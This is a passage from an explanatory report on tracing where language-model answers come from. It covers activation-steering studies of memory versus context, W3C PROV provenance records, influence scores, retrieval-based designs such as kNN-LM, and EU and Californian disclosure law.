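The researchers found a direction for authority by subtracting the average activations for rumours from those for confident claims, using prompts in which the claim was true. When they added four times this difference to Qwen2.5-7B's activations on false rumours, the share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 14% to 76%. The direction can therefore control whether the model follows the prompt, but such a large change doesn't show what the model does by itself.

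They therefore exchanged values that occur naturally. For a pair of prompts with the same false claim, they changed the activations h of the rumour version to

h′_low = h_low + (s · h_high − s · h_low) s

where s is the authority direction, scaled to length 1. This gives the rumour the confident version's value along s and leaves everything else as it was. They repeated the exchange at eight layers, did the same in the other direction, and calculated

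gap closure = [ (p_low, swapped − p_low) + (p_high − p_high, swapped) ] / (p_high − p_low)

Here p is the share of answers that follow the prompt. The formula adds the effects of two exchanges, so exchanges that worked completely would score 200%. Gap closure was 68% for Qwen2.5-7B, 56% for Llama-3.1-8B and 30% for OLMo-2-7B, or an average of 34%, 28% and 15% per exchange. Random directions had almost no effect. The authority direction therefore contributes to the choice, but most of the effect of the wording remains unexplained.

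The direction didn't transfer well to other questions. On questions about what objects are made of, the direction learned from the colour questions closed only 9% of the gap, compared with 57% for one learned from similar material questions. Both tests exchanged values taken from the material prompts. When Shih and colleagues instead inserted values from the colour prompts along the material direction, they closed 68% of the gap. The values for high and low authority seem to carry over between tasks, but each task needs its own direction.

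Another experiment, on facts about states and countries, shows the difference between decoding and control most clearly. A direction learned on one set identified the authority of claims in the other almost perfectly, but swapping values along that direction hardly changed the answers. The researchers swapped values in only one layer at a time, so swapping them in several layers at once might have had more effect.

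Authority is only one influence on whether a model answers from memory or from a document. Afendulev and colleagues used a direction in the model's activations that separates runs with a supporting document from runs with an irrelevant one. Changing activations along this direction after an answer altered the model's report of its source. When they applied the same direction while two models were answering, against the instructions in the prompt, it switched 71% and 51% of answers from the document to memory, and 85% and 73% from memory to the document.

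### When both sources contribute

Brink and colleagues' probe can label only one source as dominant. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) instead treats memory and context as shaping a text together, token by token. This fits many ordinary answers better. In a single sentence, a chatbot might take the name of a fare from a policy page and the 90-day deadline from its weights, so labeling the sentence with either source alone would be partly wrong.

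Even an answer about one fact may not fit a single label. In 140 cases, Qwen2.5-14B's answer contained the false value from the passage, the value from memory, and an objection that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as contextual, which gives the model a memory rate of 13%. Counting them as memory would raise the rate to 47%. When three people labelled a sample of this model's answers, most of their disagreements with the automatic labels were about cases like these.

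Two separate facts about each answer are more informative than one label: whether the model could have given it without the passages, and whether it follows the passages when someone alters them. For Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

| | Followed the altered passages | Kept the original value |
|---|---|---|
| Could give the value without the passages | 191 | 29 |
| Could not give it without them | 199 | 6 |

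For the 199 answers, the passages are the obvious source. For the 191, the model had the value in memory, but its answers followed the passages when they contradicted that value. With the original passages, either memory or the passages would have been enough, and neither test can show how much each contributed.

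## Records of sources, and what the law requires

The tests for whether an answer came from a model's memory or its context start with the finished answer and work backwards. A provenance record reduces that work because software records the data and steps while the system runs. MYCIN's history tree kept such a record for one program. The data behind a modern chatbot's answer may pass through many programs at several companies, so their records need a shared format.

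The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published such a format in 2013. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, describe the past with three kinds of item:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a web page or a printed book.
- An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities.
- An agent, which may be a person, an organisation or a program, bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

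In PROV, relations such as "used", "wasGeneratedBy" and "wasDerivedFrom" connect the items. Their names are in the past tense because they describe what happened, not what a system might do. PROV also has a relation called attribution, but it only assigns an entity to an agent, such as a blog post to its author.

### One chain from a file to an answer

Suppose an airline has its own language model and a search program that covers its policy pages. The record behind one reply might look like this:

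| Activity | What it used | What it generated | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Crawl file 7, a copy of many web pages | Data set 2 | Data engineer |
| Training | Data set 2, the training program and the starting weights | Model version 5 | Model developer |
| Indexing | The refund policy as it stood on 1 March | Passage 12 | Search software |
| Answering | Model version 5, passage 12 and the customer's question | Answer 901 | Chatbot, on the airline's behalf |

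An investigator reads the table from the bottom up. Answer 901 came from a step that used model version 5 and passage 12. The passage came from the March policy, and the model came from a training run on data set 2, which came from crawl file 7.

Because an entity is defined as having "fixed aspects", changing one of them produces a new entity. Moreau and Missier treat a car in Boston and the same car after a drive to Cambridge as two entities. Likewise, if the airline rewrites its policy on 1 June, the new version is a new entity. A record that leads back to the March version shows that the chatbot's prompt contained an outdated policy. The airline can also follow the record forwards from passage 12 to find every other customer whose answer used that passage.

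The chain is only as reliable as the people and programs that maintain it. A developer can add a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, so that anyone with the file can check that it is the right one. But a hash can't reveal a file that someone left out of the record. PROV also allows a record to have its own provenance, which shows who wrote it and when.

### Used, but perhaps without effect

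A complete and accurate record proves which materials each step used. It can also rule sources out, because by Moreau and Missier's definition an entity cannot affect an activity before the activity begins to use it. A web page published after the training run therefore cannot have shaped the weights, although an older page may have made the same claim.

A process can use something that doesn't affect its result. Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who mixes paint but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint while making the picture, but people wouldn't normally say the picture derives from it. PROV requires some influence before one entity counts as derived from another, but it doesn't specify how to establish that influence. If the airline records that answer 901 derives from passage 12, the evidence has to come from outside the record, for example from deleting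 the passage and running the model again.

For training data, the record is even less specific. Every answer from model version 5 has the same training history, whether the question was about refunds or football. In the two-weight model, the record of the training run lists A, B, C and D for every score, but doesn't show which of them affected a particular score.

A record of sources preserves what an investigator needs to measure how one item of training data affected the model. Someone who has both the data and the starting weights can repeat the training run without that item and compare the results.

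Other records cover a model's internal computation. Zhang, Zhou and Ujcich (2024), in *Provenance-Enabled Explainable AI*, log every value and operation as a model processes an input, to speed up feature attribution. A method that changes one feature at a time normally repeats the whole calculation for each change. With the log, the program can identify the parts that depend on that feature and recalculate only those. In their experiments, this reduced the computation for one such method by up to five orders of magnitude. The log begins with the inputs and the trained weights, so it doesn't show which training data produced those weights.

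### Joining records to influence scores

An influence score can pick out a training example without showing how the example came to be in the data. A provenance record has the opposite limitation. Missier, Torlone and colleagues (2025), in *From XAI to XEE*, combine the two:

explanation(x) = { prov(d) for every d in I(h(x)) }

Here h is the model, x is the input, I returns the training examples with the most influence on the output, and prov(d) is the recorded history of example d. They demonstrated the idea on a well-known table of Titanic passengers:

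1. A script removes columns such as the passengers' names, fills in missing ages with the median age, and turns categories such as sex into columns of ones and zeros.
2. PROLIT, their record-keeping program, observes the script and logs each change to a value.
3. A small neural network learns from the cleaned table to predict who survived.
4. TracIn ranks the training passengers by their influence on one prediction.
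5. PROLIT retrieves the history of the highest-ranked passengers and describes it in words.

The test passenger was 14-year-old Lucile Carter, and the record at the top of the ranking belonged to Lillian Asplund. Her age was missing from the original table, so the script had filled it in. An engineer with only the influence scores would have seen an ordinary age and had no reason to doubt it. (The paper's diagram gives the filled-in age as 5, although the median in this data set is 28, so the example is probably simplified.)

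Missier and colleagues didn't check whether Asplund's record affected the prediction, and they only speculate that the three highest-ranked passengers resembled Carter in age or sex. If TracIn selected the wrong passenger's record, an accurate history of that record wouldn't correct the mistake. The method also works only with explanations that consist of training examples, which rules out SHAP. So far, the system handles only tables, and Missier and colleagues expect difficulties with large data sets and complex models.

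Even a correct record may be too detailed for most readers. Kalo and Guha describe a prototype chatbot that answers questions about a machine-learning result by putting the result's provenance into a language model's prompt. They tested it with six kinds of simulated user. Another language model gave the conversations average scores of 4.2 to 5.0 out of 5 for correctness and 3.4 to 4.0 for transparency. No people took part, so these scores are weak evidence that such a chatbot would help anyone. The chatbot can also mix the record with knowledge from its own weights, which has no provenance record.

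### Designs that keep sources apart

Ordinary training blends all the sources into the same weights, and attribution decay means that removing any one source may change very little. Some designs avoid part of the problem by keeping text outside the weights. Retrieval puts passages in the prompt, while kNN-LM, which Khandelwal and colleagues introduced in 2020, searches a store of examples each time it predicts a token.

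Each entry in the store pairs the model's activations for a piece of text with the token that came next. The program finds the entries closest to the current activations and lets them vote, with a weight of exp(−d) for an entry at distance d. It then blends the result with the model's own prediction:

p(y) = λ p_store(y) + (1 − λ) p_model(y)

Suppose the text so far is "You can claim within", and the model alone gives "90" a probability of 0.2. The three closest entries are X, at distance 0, followed by "90"; Y, at distance 1, followed by "90"; and Z, at distance 1, followed by "30". Their weights are 1, 0.37 and 0.37, so the store gives "90" a probability of 0.788. If λ is 0.25, the final probability is 0.347, which the program can divide exactly into 0.144 from X, 0.053 from Y and 0.150 from the model's weights.

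Removing X requires deleting one entry but no retraining. If no other entry takes its place, the probability falls to 0.275. This drop of 0.072 is only half of X's contribution, because the votes of Y and Z now count for more. So even in a design with visible sources, a source's contribution differs from its leave-one-out effect.

The 0.150 from the weights remains untraceable. In the original experiments, the store mostly held text that the model had also trained on, so deleting an entry would not have removed what the weights had learned from the same text. SILO, a 2023 design by Min and colleagues, avoids this overlap by training the weights only on public-domain and openly licensed text and keeping riskier material, such as copyrighted books, in the store. A copyright owner can then withdraw a work by having its entries deleted. The design needs a very large store, with one entry for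 each token, and a search at every step of the answer.

Source-aware training, which Khalifa and colleagues tested, leaves the knowledge in the weights and teaches the model to give the source document's identifier. The model generates this identifier like any other output, so it can be wrong. In kNN-LM, by contrast, an entry is part of the calculation that produces the token. Deleting a document's identifier would not delete what the model had learned from the document.

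### A right to the reasons for a decision

Developers choose whether to adopt these designs, but the law requires some of them to disclose reasons or sources. European Union law covers the two duties in separate provisions.

The main provision on reasons is Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The right covers at least decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation mentions an explanation only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage. In 2016, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR therefore contained no right to an explanation.

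The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, took the other view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too low. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score and told her it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score suggested very good credit, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal, according to the Viennese court that referred the case.

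The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used. "Actually applied" in effect requires the explanation to be faithful. If Dun & Bradstreet had used one calculation for the refusal and described another, it would have to explain the one it used. But the ruling provides no test for faithfulness. For a neural network, a judge would probably need an expert to check the explanation against the model.

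The Court also ruled that a company can't comply just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, suggests telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. The ruling doesn't specify which counterfactual to give when several are true.

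The Viennese court also asked whether the woman was entitled to "information on the origin of the parameters or input variables". The Court of Justice didn't mention origin in its answer. Another part of Article 15 covers sources, but only for data about the person that the company got from someone else. An applicant might learn from this where a credit agency found their address, but not which earlier customers' records trained a model to treat that address as a risk.

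French law comes somewhat closer to combining the two. When a public body uses an algorithm to reach a decision about someone, that person can ask for the data processed, their source, and any weights the algorithm applied to their case. This information doesn't trace the weights to training records.

### Trade secrets and other people's data

Dun & Bradstreet argued that it didn't have to disclose more because its method was a trade secret. An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought that the customer needed at least the personal data used in the calculation, the formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check that this information was accurate, the expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, which would have involved other people's data.

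The Court of Justice did not accept the company's refusal, but it also did not order disclosure of this whole list. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that normally denied access if it would endanger a trade secret. The Court held that a country can't decide the outcome in advance, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

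The same procedure could matter for explanations that use training examples. A bank might want to show a rejected applicant the records of similar customers who failed to repay their loans, but those customers have data protection rights too. A counterfactual avoids this conflict because it contains only the applicant's own data and changes to it.

### Article 86 and the postponed rules

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a second right to an explanation, for decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess credit or job applications. A person who believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR provision, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated,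 so it can apply when an employee makes the final choice. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

The online copy of *Article 86* at artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the provision's starting date as 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act shortly before then, through a regulation dated 8 July and published in the EU's official journal on 24 July, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the regulation took effect three days later.

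The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the rules that classify high-risk systems and set requirements for them. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product-safety law. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its date didn't change.

That doesn't make the right usable yet. Under another amended provision, the Act applies to a high-risk system on the market before the postponed date only if its design changes significantly afterward. Together, these provisions seem to leave Article 86 with few or no systems to cover before December 2027, and a bank that keeps an older system unchanged might escape it even then. A court could interpret them differently. For now, a rejected loan applicant has a much firmer basis in the GDPR.

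The postponement also affects provenance records. The delayed chapter requires developers of high-risk systems to consider the origin of their training data when managing it, and to design the systems to log events automatically. These records are mainly for the companies involved and the authorities, so they wouldn't give the public a list of sources.

### Public summaries of training data

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The Omnibus changes several dates in the Act but neither of these. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who don't comply.

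The Commission published a template for the summaries in July 2025. Developers must name the large public data sets they used. For text they collected from the web themselves, they list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer. Developers give the total amount of text only as a range, and the middle range runs from a billion to ten trillion tokens. Steerling, which was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, falls into the same range as a model trained on 1.35 billion.

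California has a similar law, Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems that developers have released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and made available to Californians. Developers must publish a high-level summary of their data sets, including:

- their sources or owners
- the number of data points, which may be a general range
- whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information
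- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- how the developer cleaned or modified them
- when the developer collected them

This covers some matters that a list of domain names leaves out, but it doesn't require the developer to identify individual works.

AI companies object that even such summaries can reveal trade secrets. If developers use similar model designs, their products may differ because of how they choose and prepare their data, which a competitor could copy. xAI, the developer of Grok, sued California in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and compels it to speak. The law still took effect on schedule.

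Rights holders object that the summaries disclose too little. Organisations representing European authors, musicians and publishers criticised the Commission's template in a joint statement soon after it appeared. Under the 10% rule, a developer that collects text from a million domains lists 100,000 of them, and a novelist's personal website is probably among the other 900,000. Even a listed domain may contain millions of pages, and the summary doesn't show which ones the developer used. A named data set is more helpful if its contents are public, because the novelist can then search it for their books.

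The trade-secret argument is strongest for the proportions of the data mixture and the filtering methods. It is weaker when someone asks about a single work, because confirming that a particular novel was in the training data would reveal little about the rest. Such requests could follow the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, under which a court or authority sees the full record and decides how much to disclose. The template instead sets the same balance between secrecy and disclosure for all developers and rights holders.

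A more detailed summary would help an author prove that a developer had used their work, but not that the work had influenced any answer.

### Why one duty cannot stand in for the other

| Provision | Who receives the information | What they learn | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person the decision concerns | How the company used their data to reach the result | Applies |
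| AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Applies formally, but probably covers few systems before December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | The public | The main data sets and largest web sources | Applies to models released since August 2025; older ones have until August 2027 |
| California's AB 2013 | The public | A high-level description of the data sets | Applies |

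A bank that used the small loan model could satisfy the GDPR by telling the applicant at (2, 1) that raising the first number by 1/3 would have secured approval, without revealing anything about the training data. If the bank instead published all four training records, it would still have to explain its decision to the applicant. A determined applicant could fit the model to four records and work out the answer, but doing so with thousands would be impractical, and the records themselves would not be the concise account that the Court requires.

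The duties also tend to fall on different companies. A bank's credit model isn't a general-purpose model, so Article 53 doesn't require a public summary of its training data. The developer of a general-purpose model must publish one, but it usually makes no decisions about the people whose work it used.

Some answers aren't covered by either kind of duty. Suppose an airline's chatbot in the EU gave a customer the wrong refund rule today. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that, since 2 August 2026, the provider must make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. But a general reply about refunds is probably not a decision under Article 15(1)(h), and a summary of the model's training data wouldn't include a policy page the airline retrieved later. None of the four provisions would entitle the customer to know where the 90 days came from.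 The airline could check which page was in the prompt if it had kept a record.
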